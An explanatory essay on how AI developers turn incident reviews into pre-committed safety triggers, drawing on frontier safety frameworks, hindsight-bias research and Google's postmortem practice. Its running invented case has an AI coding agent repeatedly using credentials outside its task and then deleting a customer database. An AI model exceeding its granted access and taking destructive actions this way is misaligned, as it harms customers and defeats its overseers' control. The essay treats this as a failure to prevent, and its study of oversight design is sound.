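# From incident reviews to pre-committed safety triggers at AI developers

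## Triggers, resolutions and incident reviews

An incident review, or postmortem, is an organisation's written account of what happened in a failure, why it happened, and what will change. AI developers publish such reviews when their models or products go wrong. Some lessons from these reviews become triggers. A trigger is a rule, set in advance, that a named person or body must take a stated action by a stated time if someone makes a stated observation. Other lessons stay resolutions, which are intentions to do better with no condition, measure or owner. Developers also write triggers before anything has gone wrong, in policies for severe risk known as frontier safety frameworks. Evidence on how lessons become triggers, and on whether developers then act on those triggers, comes from psychology, older safety-critical industries and the developers' own record.

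### One lesson, written twice

In an invented case, a developer lets an AI coding agent, a model that carries out programming tasks on its own, work on internal systems. Over nine days, the agent logs in six times with credentials that nobody gave it for the task. Each time, the monitoring software raises an alert and the engineer on duty closes it as noise. On the tenth day, the agent deletes a customer database. The reviewers find that staff received the warnings but did not act on them.

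A first draft of the lesson reads: "We will take such warnings more seriously." A second draft is longer:

> If the access log shows an agent using a credential outside its task's permission list twice within seven days, the head of infrastructure security checks the entries. Unless they are logging errors, she suspends the agent's access to internal systems within four hours of the second entry. If she has not decided by then, the access system suspends it automatically. The agent regains access only after its team has shown the chief security officer the cause and the results of 200 repeat runs, in an isolated copy of the systems, with no recurrence. The security committee reviews this rule on 1 June.

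The developer cannot fail to keep the first draft, a resolution, because almost any later conduct is compatible with taking warnings "more seriously" than before. The second draft is a nine-part trigger that the developer can plainly break. In the invented case, it would have fired by the third login, before three more logins and the deletion.

| Part | What it settles | In the example |
|---|---|---|
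| Observation | What someone must see | An agent uses a credential outside its permission list |
| Measure | How to count or score it | Entries in the access log |
| Threshold | How much is enough | Two within seven days |
| Action | What must happen | Suspend the agent's access |
| Decision owner | Who decides and answers for it | Head of infrastructure security |
| Deadline | By when | Four hours after the second entry |
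| Default action | What happens without a decision | Automatic suspension |
| Restart condition | What must be shown, and to whom, before work resumes | The cause and 200 clean runs, to the chief security officer |
| Review date | When to reconsider the rule | 1 June |

A rule that specifies only an observation, a threshold and an action can still fail. If nobody owns the decision, each engineer can assume that another is handling it. The rule also needs a default action, or the agent will keep running when the decision owner is asleep, undecided or under pressure to ship. A restart condition helps prevent people from switching a suspended agent back on just because they miss using it. Thresholds can also become outdated. Once the developer runs ten times as many agents, two entries in a week may be normal, and it is better for a committee to change the number openly than for engineers to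 learn to ignore it.

Outsiders can check a trigger if someone who attended none of the meetings can tell from the rule and the log whether the condition was met, at what hour, and whether the action followed. With the second draft, she can tell from the timestamps. She could not if the threshold were "a concerning number of entries", or if the only record were the team's own summary. Published policies often fail this test. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that developers often rely on internal proprietary tests, so third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

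The outsider also needs to know which version of the rule was in force. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks with the developers' own accounts of what they had changed. Those accounts failed to identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% if a vague mention counts as disclosure. A language model did the first pass of the coding and Zhu alone adjudicated it, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Even at the lower figure, an auditor who relied on the developer's account would miss material changes to the rules they were checking conduct against.

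### Incident reviews and blame

Incident reviews at technology companies owe much of their modern form to the engineers who keep large online services running. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes a record of the incident, its impact, the steps staff took to contain it, its causes, and the follow-up actions that should prevent a repeat. These follow-up actions, called action items, ideally have an owner, a deadline and a test of completion. An action item such as "Add an alert for unlisted credentials" is finished once the alert exists, whereas a trigger stays in force even if its condition doesn't come true for years. In the invented case, the developer already had the alert but had no rule about what to do when it went off.

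In a blameless review, reviewers assume that the people involved acted reasonably on what they knew, and look for faults in the system around them. Google traces the practice to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill. The rationale is that staff who expect punishment hide problems, which then recur. In the invented case, reviewers would ask why closing the alerts looked sensible, rather than which engineer closed them, and might find that the same software raised forty false alarms a day. A writer who avoids naming anyone in the account of what happened may also avoid naming anyone in the plan for the future, which leaves the plan vague. But the plan can name the head of infrastructure security as decision owner for the next incident without blaming anyone for the last one.

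### Where frontier safety frameworks came from

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. Most contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt. The idea came from ARC Evals (now METR), a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, and much of the content came from the researcher Paul Christiano. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five questions for developers: which observations would make it unsafe to continue, which protections are necessary, how tests will catch early warning signs, whether the developer will pause if protections lag behind, and how others can verify all this. METR hoped to move developers from "broad caution-oriented principles to specific commitments", that is, from resolutions to triggers.

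The first framework was Anthropic's (2023) Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, with stricter security and deployment rules at each level. One threshold for level 3 was a 50% aggregate success rate on tasks that test whether a model could replicate itself and sustain itself without human help. Anthropic promised to run its tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, training effort adjusted for better methods) and every three months. It also aimed to make the tests trigger early, with a sixfold safety margin.

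If a test was positive and the protections for the next level were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and then analyse the risk. If the analysis showed that the test had been too cautious, training could continue once the company had written new tests and amended the policy with the board's approval. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed that level, staff would lock down the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and a group including the chief executive and the chief information security officer would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic would then conduct a postmortem and change the policy.

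The document contains most parts of a trigger. Training pauses before anyone argues about whether the test was fair and stays paused while people disagree, so the pause works as a default action. The same document also contains a resolution. Anthropic planned to monitor its internal use of level-3 models for, among other things, "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions". The document describes the response to such an attempt as follows: "Alarms are treated seriously and responded to promptly." That sentence has no threshold or owner, and it is nearly the same as the first draft of the invented lesson.

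Governments took up the idea eight months later. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They would set thresholds for intolerable risk, state what they would do if a model met them, and assign roles and responsibilities for doing it. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy the model. The commitments were voluntary, but they ended with the outsider's test, that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

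Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published frameworks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. Zhu's count in September 2026 was still twelve. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had published none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The state law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers in California to publish a framework and, within thirty days of materially modifying it, to publish the new text with a justification.

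### Karnofsky's if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explained the idea at length for new readers, a year after METR had set out its main components. Karnofsky had worked with METR on the original proposal, and he disclosed in the paper that he is married to Anthropic's president. An if-then commitment, as he describes it, has the form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary.

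His worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "if" is a capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire. A model crosses it when it can interactively advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His notes roughly define this person as someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and suggest that a "substantial" chance might be anything above 10%. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from extracting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to get the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor store such a model until it can.

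Measuring whether a model has reached the tripwire is difficult. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would give novices the model and basic equipment, ask them to build and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group. Karnofsky therefore considers more practical substitutes. Volunteers could attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless pathogen. Human experts could play the part of a future model over a chat channel, to show where advice helps most. The easiest option is a question-and-answer test, the most common kind when he wrote. Such tests are much easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably safe, but passing them is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. He therefore suggests a buffer, so that the "then" part of the commitment applies once tests place a model near the tripwire.

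Three months later, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he noted that the published thresholds left much room for interpretation. He proposed the "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run, such as having the model guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model does well on that test, no practical way remains to show that it lacks the dangerous capability, and the developer should arguably act by default as though the model has it.

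Much of the appeal of if-then commitments is political. People who expect dangerous models soon can expect safeguards soon, while people who think the danger is remote have to accept little beyond some tests. But the example commitment has no deadline and assigns no one to make the decision. Karnofsky leaves compliance to boards, outside auditors and, eventually, regulators, and he lets early voluntary commitments include an escape clause in case a less careful rival is about to pull ahead. He also wrote that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low.

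That weakness became the main dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic issued a third version of its policy. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new version abandoned many earlier commitments. Karnofsky (2026) defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describing the policy's original purpose as a "forcing function" that would make a company work hard on safeguards because falling short of its own published standard would be embarrassing, even if the commitment was not ironclad. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. The commenter has the stronger argument about the word "commitment", but Karnofsky is still partly right, because a rule that its author can revoke may change what people prepare for, provided that revoking it in public has bad consequences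 for the author.

### Capability triggers and event triggers

Karnofsky's example is a capability trigger, which depends on what a model can do. Someone has to establish this by testing, ideally before any harm occurs. The invented rule about credentials is an event trigger, which depends on what records show a model or system did. A capability test can miss an ability because the testers prompted the model badly, or report an ability when the model has only memorised similar tasks. An event trigger rests on firmer facts, but it fires only after something has happened, so it is most useful where small events come before large ones.

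Some published thresholds look like event triggers but don't require an event. Anterola and colleagues contrast OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks, which is based on what the model can do, with Google DeepMind's, which is based on the additional harm expected from it. Because expected harm is a forecast, Google DeepMind's threshold, like OpenAI's, can be met before any attack occurs.

Incident reviews mostly yield event triggers because they begin with something that happened, while frameworks mostly contain capability triggers. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, and none of the nine common elements it identified is a rule about what to do after an incident. So a developer that learns something from a failure will often find no obvious place for it in the framework. An incident can still set off a capability trigger. Under Anthropic's first policy, the company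 would stop deploying a model to new customers if it emerged that the model could pass a test it had earlier seemed to fail, and an incident is one way for that to emerge. Karnofsky thought if-then commitments were a poor fit for risks that build up over many smaller incidents, which he would leave to people noticing and reacting. The invented case is a small example of such a build-up, and noticing the problem was not enough there, since the monitoring software detected it six times.

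California's SB 53 contains an event trigger for reporting. According to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the law does not cover decisions about deployment, so a developer can report on time and still keep the model running.

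## Experiments on hindsight and on if-then plans

Everyone who writes an incident review knows how the incident ended. In the invented case of the coding agent, the reviewers have to judge the sixth alert as the engineer saw it when she closed it, before the agent deleted a customer database. Psychologists have studied for fifty years how badly people set aside their knowledge of an outcome. They have also studied whether people who resolve to act differently follow through, and whether an if-then plan helps them do so.

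### What knowing the outcome does to judgment

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable after it has happened than it was beforehand. The standard tests come from Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words about an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that stated one of four possible endings as fact, with a different ending for each group, so three of the four were told a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage.

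| Ending | Estimate by students who read no ending | Estimate by students who read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using two historical events and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, being told that an outcome had happened raised students' estimates of its probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The odds they gave it roughly doubled, and the increase was larger for outcomes that had seemed less likely. Being told a false outcome also raised the estimates, so the students cannot simply have been recognising evidence that pointed to the real one.

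The ending also changed which facts students thought were relevant. One sentence in the passage said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated its relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 for those who thought the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 for those who had read no ending. This may be the more troubling result for incident reviews, because much of a reviewer's job is picking out the relevant facts. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the American surprise at Pearl Harbor, as saying that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear", while beforehand it is obscure and has conflicting meanings.

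Asking people to disregard the ending did little to reduce its effect. In a second experiment, students who had read an ending were told to answer as if they had not. They still rated it 9.2 percentage points more likely, on average, than students who had never seen it. The effect varied between endings, and there was almost no difference for the British victory (29.8% against 29.4%), which Fischhoff could attribute only to chance. In a third experiment, students had to guess the answers of other students who did not know the ending, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. A reviewer who asks what a reasonable engineer would have thought at the time faces much the same task.

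Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found the bias again, with an effect size of d = 0.60 (the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations). FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a public record of replications, lists this success and two failures. Seda and colleagues (2025), who reported one of the failures, concluded that the 1975 experiment replicates poorly.

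Those failures count for less because the evidence for hindsight bias comes from many experiments. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found an average effect of r = 0.17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found d = 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. The two estimates are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35 when groups are of equal size. At d = 0.39, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher likelihood rating than about 65% of those who do not know it.

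Both analyses also found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, so the average may overstate the bias in judgments about real events. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that hindsight would change the decisions of at most 7 to 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome, and might change nobody's. The bias is therefore modest, but it tends to push reviewers in the same direction, so adding more reviewers who know the outcome will not average it out.

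### How the bias arises

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, divide the bias into three components. Memory distortion is misremembering what one said or thought earlier, as when a manager who approved the agent's access without hesitation recalls having had doubts. Inevitability is a belief about the world, that the deletion had to happen under the circumstances. Foreseeability is a belief about one's own ability to predict the event, the feeling of having known it all along. The components can occur separately. Someone may think that an accident was bound to happen and still insist that he could not have known.

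They also have partly different causes. Learning an outcome strengthens the memories that fit it and leaves the others inactive, which distorts recall. The sense of inevitability comes mainly from finding a coherent causal story for the event. A surprising event produces more hindsight bias only if people manage to explain the surprise. An incident review is an attempt to turn a surprise into a coherent story, so a well-told review may leave its readers with more hindsight bias than a muddled one. In one experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, a computer animation of a road accident more than doubled the bias compared with text and a diagram.

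The feeling of having known depends more on motive and on how easily an explanation comes to mind. The evidence here conflicts, with some studies finding less hindsight bias after bad outcomes and others finding more. Roese and Vohs offer one possible explanation, which is that people who had control over an event protect themselves by saying nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders flatter themselves by saying they did. If so, the team that ran the coding agent would understate how foreseeable the incident was and the company's critics would overstate it, and a review panel drawn entirely from either group would make the same error as that group.

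Hindsight also affects when people remember becoming suspicious. Fessel, Epstude and Roese had people repeatedly estimate how likely a certain ending was as a sequence of events unfolded, then try to recreate those estimates afterwards. According to Roese and Vohs, the participants remembered the pattern of their estimates well but shifted all of it earlier. The sequences lasted less than a minute, far less than a nine-day incident. Still, a reviewer who relies on recollection could get the order of people's suspicions right but date each of them too early. A trigger with a four-hour deadline depends on those dates. The bias also grows over time, which is a reason to take statements soon after an incident and to rely on timestamps where they exist.

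### Judging decisions and precautions afterwards

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tried to separate it from hindsight bias by telling people the odds. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty undergraduates rated the quality of the decision on a scale from -3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and -0.05 when he died, although the stated risk was 8% both times.

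Baron and Hershey questioned eight of the students afterwards. Seven said that outcomes should not count, but all seven had shown the bias. Four of the eight believed that they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated successful decisions higher. A later experiment used bets on a fair roulette wheel, so no relevant fact could be hidden. On a scale from -30 to 30, a man who chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 was rated 7.5 if he won and -6.5 if he lost.

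Twenty students are a weak basis for a general claim, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* and found the effect again. They gave different outcomes to different people, so nobody could simply repeat a rating they remembered, as some of the original students had done.

Knowing the outcome also affects how professionals judge real cases. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists to rate the care. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury changed from temporary to permanent and rose by 28 points when it changed the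 other way. This experiment comes closest to an incident review, because experts were judging colleagues in their own field from a written file. It suggests that a developer's reviewers could judge the same decision to close an alert more harshly if a customer database was lost than if a test copy was lost.

However, outcomes are sometimes fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a reviewer often knows less than the person who made the decision, so a disaster is some reason to suspect that the decision was bad. This argument weakens as the reviewer learns what the decision-maker knew. Once the reviewer has the logs, messages and risk estimates, the loss of the database is almost no further evidence of how well anyone reasoned.

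Reviewers also judge precautions that nobody took. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) used the case of a city that could hire an operator to raise its new drawbridge if winter debris threatened to dam the river. The usual legal test of negligence compares the cost of a precaution with the damage multiplied by its probability. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so under this test the city should hire him if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeds 10%. Seventy-six Stanford students listened to about half an hour of testimony. Some heard it as part of a planning hearing before the winter, and 24% of them chose to hire the operator. The others heard nearly the same testimony in a trial after a flood, and 56.9% of them held that the city should have hired him.

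The experiment has weak points. The students decided alone, people are more inclined to assign blame in a trial than in a planning meeting, and many students seem to have anchored their estimates on the 10% line. But *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, an experiment based on a criminal case, also found the bias in professional judges' findings of negligence.

Kamin and Rachlinski stop short of saying that the people who judged before the flood were right and the others wrong. People may underrate disasters that have not yet happened, in which case the flood corrected a mistake. Fischhoff similarly notes that his experiments show that knowing the outcome changes judgments, but not which judgment is accurate, because nobody can say what the true probability of a unique event was. According to Roese and Vohs, what people learn from an outcome helps them decide what to do next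 but misleads them when they use it to grade those who could not have known. A developer may therefore be right to adopt a stricter rule after a failure, even if the staff who worked under the looser one behaved sensibly.

### Which remedies work

Warnings about hindsight bias do not work. Kamin and Rachlinski list earlier studies in which researchers told people about the bias, urged them to try harder or paid them for unbiased answers, all without success. In one version of their own experiment, the judge reminded jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and told them to think of ways events might have gone differently. In that version, 56.0% held the city liable, compared with 57.7% without these instructions. A paragraph about hindsight at the top of a postmortem template would probably have just as little effect.

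Making people state reasons for other outcomes works better. In a study by Arkes and colleagues (1988), described by Roese and Vohs, physicians read a patient's symptoms, learned which of several diagnoses had proved correct, and judged how likely each had been. Some first had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true. Their hindsight bias was smaller, though it did not disappear. The jurors in the flood experiment were only told to imagine alternatives, which suggests that people have to produce the reasons themselves. Roese and Vohs recommend asking for no more than two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of ten may take the difficulty as a sign that the case could only have gone one way.

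How much this method reduces hindsight bias is uncertain. Roese and Vohs call it consistently effective, yet Guilbault and colleagues found that studies which tried to reduce the bias did not produce smaller effects than the rest. Grouping written reasons with useless warnings could hide a remedy that works. The successes may also be fewer or weaker than a narrative review makes them look. Either way, a reviewer who writes down two alternative outcomes can at best reduce the bias.

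Legal scholars have proposed splitting a trial so that jurors judge the defendant's conduct before they learn what it led to. Kamin and Rachlinski think this may be the only way to remove hindsight bias entirely, but they see great practical difficulties, one being that jurors can guess that something went wrong because there is a trial. A software company could hide the outcome more easily. It could give an engineer from another team the access logs for the first nine days of the incident, mixed with logs from quiet weeks, and ask her which entries she would escalate, without telling her which logs ended in a deletion or whether any did.

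The 2004 meta-analysis found no link between expertise and the size of hindsight bias, but Roese and Vohs suspect that expertise protects people whose work gives them quick and clear feedback, as weather forecasting does. Engineers who respond to routine outages may get such feedback, but those who assess rare and severe failures of AI systems get very little.

Writing down one's expectations beforehand does not seem to be enough to prevent hindsight bias either. Many scientists preregister their studies, recording their predictions before seeing the data, partly to guard against this bias. In *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, Blank, Bernstein and colleagues tested whether it works. Among 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences, those who had preregistered found their results about as expected in retrospect as the others did (r = -0.01), according to Rubin's *Preregistration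 and the Hindsight Bias*. The study measured how expected the results felt to the people who had made the predictions. Someone else can still compare a dated prediction with what happened, which is the better reason to keep one for an incident review.

### Two errors in turning a failure into a rule

No participant in these experiments was asked to write a safety rule, so the claim that biased judgments lead to badly written triggers is an inference. Two errors still seem likely.

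Hindsight can lead a reviewer to overrate how clear the warning was. If the monitoring software was raising forty false alarms a day, the engineers had no means of telling the six credential alerts from the rest, however attentive they were. A reviewer to whom those six alerts seem unmistakable in retrospect may conclude that the engineers were only inattentive and should resolve to take such alerts more seriously. The reviewer may also set a threshold that would certainly have caught the last failure without checking, by back-testing it on uneventful records, how often harmless activity would reach it.

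The other error is to fit the rule to the last failure. Roese and Vohs list myopia, a narrowed search for causes, among the main consequences of hindsight bias. They cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes's argument that people looking ahead can see how many causes might lead to many outcomes, but when they look back they fix on the one outcome that occurred and trace it to one or a few causes. A reviewer who thinks this way will write a rule about credentials outside the permission list. That rule would not stop an agent that deletes a database with a credential it was entitled to use, or one that copies customer records out of the company without deleting anything. Listing two or three such alternatives takes an hour and is the same exercise that reduced the physicians' bias.

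Hindsight can also keep people from learning anything from an event. Fischhoff argues that when an event seems predictable in retrospect, people test their beliefs only weakly and find little reason to change them. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), he warned again that people who see no surprises in the past risk being surprised often in the future. A reviewer can guard against this by recording, before the explanation is complete, what surprised the people involved.

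### If-then plans

A developer can write a good rule and then fail to act on it. Psychologists have observed the same problem in individuals, who often form sincere intentions and don't act on them. In *Implementation Intentions*, Peter Gollwitzer (1999) distinguished goal intentions, which have the form "I intend to achieve Z", from implementation intentions, which add when and how to act, in the form "If situation X arises, I will do Y." The two closely resemble a resolution and a trigger, although an implementation intention needs no deadline, decision owner or restart condition, because one person does everything.

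Gollwitzer argues that naming the situation in advance keeps it active in memory, so the person notices it when it comes. He also argues that linking it to a particular response lets the person begin to act without deliberating again, when she may be tired, distracted or tempted. In an experiment that Gollwitzer and Brandstätter published in 1997, students agreed to write a report on how they had spent Christmas Eve and to send it in soon afterwards. Some also decided in advance when and where they would write it. About seven in ten of these students finished on time, compared with about a third of the others.

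Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, pooled 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants and found that if-then plans had an average effect of d = 0.65 on goal achievement, which psychologists regard as medium to large. The average person with a plan does better than about 74% of people without one. The plans helped people start on a goal and keep going despite distractions. They also helped people abandon a failing course of action, which is the use that matters most for a rule about halting work.

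*The When and How of Planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2024) brought the count to 642 tests. Average effects ranged from d = 0.27 to d = 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome, so the earlier figure is near the top of the newer range. Plans worked better if they had an explicit if-then form, if people rehearsed them, and if people were strongly motivated to reach the goal. The first two findings are encouraging because a developer can choose how to word its triggers and can hold drills. The third is a warning, because plans seem to help people do what they already want to do, and the experiments give little reason to think that plans create that motivation. Gollwitzer introduced the idea and co-wrote both analyses, so an analysis by researchers with no stake in it would be welcome.

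The mechanism does not carry over directly to organisations, because a company has no single memory in which a situation can stay active and no habitual response like a person's. Instead, monitoring software can detect the situation, and a default action can provide a response that needs no fresh deliberation. The developer in the invented case had monitoring software but no default action.

### Stopping a project that is failing

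Many triggers require people to stop something they have invested in, and people are bad at this. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action that one chose, often to justify the original choice. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of reducing it. Business students chose which of two products should receive a company's marketing money, learned that their choice had done badly, and then decided how to divide a further sum.

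One method that worked was to have the students set minimum targets at the outset, with the understanding that a result below the minimum would lead to a change of policy. Students who did this put less of the new money into the failing product. Such a target is an observation with a threshold, fixed before anyone has a failure to explain away. The targets made a difference even though they contained no default action, since the students could still spend as they liked.

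Two other methods in the same experiment also reduced escalation. The experimenters either told the students that others would judge them on how they made the decision, not on its results, or made a bad result less threatening to them. Both methods resemble the rationale for blameless reviews. They suggest that blamelessness is useful before a failure as well as after it, because a decision owner who will not suffer for having started a project has less reason to continue it.

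Companies mostly make such decisions in groups. In *Attenuating the Escalation of Commitment to a Faltering Project in Decision-Making Groups* (2015), Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer had small groups decide how much to keep investing in a project after bad news about its progress. All the groups had the goal of making the best decision. Some also adopted an if-then plan to view the project as neutral observers, with no responsibility for earlier choices, whenever they were about to decide. Groups with the plan cut back their investment, while those with only the goal tended to keep funding the project.

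The "then" in this plan was a change of viewpoint rather than an order to stop, so the result supports automatic halts a little less and choosing the right decision owner a little more. If imagining being uninvolved helps a group, giving the decision to someone who is uninvolved may help more. In the earlier example, the head of infrastructure security, who did not build the coding agent, decides on its access. However, the experiment did not test this arrangement, and an outsider may understand the project less well than the people who run it.

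### From students to firms under competition

Most of this evidence comes from people, often students, pursuing a single goal of their own, often for a few days or less. The same person makes the plan, meets the situation and acts. In a company, different people usually do these things. A safety team may write the trigger, a night-shift engineer may see the log entry, and an executive may have to give up a launch date. The safety team's rehearsal of the plan does not help the executive remember it.

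The situations in the experiments are also easy to recognise, such as the arrival of Christmas Day or a group receiving bad news. But specialists can dispute for weeks whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and the people with the most to lose from a positive answer may be the ones who run the test. The students who set minimum sales targets worked from figures that the experimenters supplied, so they could not dispute the measurement.

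Sheeran and colleagues found that the effect of if-then plans depends on strong motivation, which is a particular problem for developers in competition. A student who plans to exercise on Monday still wants to be fit when Monday comes, but a developer that sincerely wants to halt at a threshold when it writes the rule may want to much less two years later, when a rival is about to release a stronger model. It can then rewrite the rule, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped many of its earlier commitments. The experiments measured whether people carry out a plan they still hold, not whether a board keeps a plan that has become expensive and that it has the power to change. Laboratory studies of students are unlikely to settle that, and industries in which stopping costs money offer a better test.

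## Studies of incident reviews in software and hospitals

After a failure at a company, a group agrees on what happened, writes down what should change and passes the work to others, some of whom will have changed jobs before the same danger recurs. Google has published a detailed account of how its engineers do this. Researchers in hospitals have counted what such reviews recommend and how much of it gets done.

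### How Google runs a review

Google advises teams to decide, before any incident occurs, which criteria will trigger a review. Common criteria are user-visible disruption beyond a set threshold, any data loss, intervention by the on-call engineer (such as undoing a release), a repair that takes longer than a set time, and a monitoring failure, which usually means that a person noticed the problem first. Anyone with a stake in an incident can also ask for a review. Setting the criteria in advance makes it harder for a team to decide afterwards that an embarrassing failure was too small to write up.

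Review triggers based on disruption, data loss or failed monitoring would have led to a review in the invented case of the coding agent only after the database was gone. For nine days the agent disrupted nothing and lost no data, and the monitoring software raised its alerts. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015), a guide to incident reviews in hospitals, recommends choosing cases by risk instead of harm. Staff score each event, including close calls, by how bad the outcome could plausibly have been and how likely it is. According to the guide, close calls happen 10 to 300 times as often as the harm they precede. With this kind of scoring, the agent's second login with a credential outside its task could have prompted a review while the database still existed.

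Once a review begins, Google's incident software automatically adds the timeline, chat logs, severity and how staff detected the problem to the draft. The people who handled the incident help write the rest, including the causes. Senior engineers then check whether the draft preserves the key data, assesses the full impact, examines the causes in enough depth and proposes suitable fixes. Google shares the finished review widely and adds it to a searchable store of thousands of reviews dating back to 2009.

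Hospitals that follow the National Patient Safety Foundation interview the staff involved in an incident but, unlike Google, keep them off the review team, because they may demand excessive remedies out of guilt or steer colleagues away from their own part. A developer could use Google's arrangement to establish what happened, since it probably yields a fuller account, and the hospital arrangement to write rules that will bind other people, since it seems safer for that purpose.

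Engineers file the resulting action items in the bug tracker, each with an owner and a priority. The priority, from P0 (high) to P3 (trivial), reflects the risk that the incident will recur if nobody does the work. If users noticed the outage, the review must contain at least one P0 or P1 item.

Google illustrates this with one of its own failures. Engineers were retiring a rack of servers with an automated tool, which failed partway through, so they ran it again. By then the tool's list of machines to erase was empty, and the software treated an empty list as no filter. Within minutes it had erased the disks of every server of that type worldwide. Few users noticed, because Google's main data centres took over the traffic, but reinstalling the machines took two days.

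Google published a real incident review beside a deliberately poor version. The poor version blames named engineers, has four owners, appears four months late and proposes to make humans "less error-prone". The real one came out within a week, and each of its action items has an owner and a tracking number. One item adds an alert that fires when more than a set share of machines is out of service, and another prevents any single operation from affecting several classes of server at once. A similar incident took place three years later, and Google credits the earlier action items with greatly reducing its speed and extent. This is a single case reported by the company itself, but few organisations report even this much about whether a review made the next failure less harmful.

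### Rewriting a vague action item

*Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017) describes how Google's engineers word the tasks that follow an incident review. Each item should be actionable, meaning that it starts with a verb and leads to a useful outcome. It should also be specific, with a narrow scope, and bounded, so that anyone can tell when the work is finished.

| Quality | Poor wording | Better wording |
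|---|---|---|
| Actionable | Investigate monitoring for this scenario. | Add alerting for all cases where this service returns >1% errors. |
| Specific | Fix the issue that caused the outage. | Handle invalid postal code in user address form input safely. |
| Bounded | Make sure engineer checks that database schema can be parsed before updating. | Add automated presubmit check for schema changes. |

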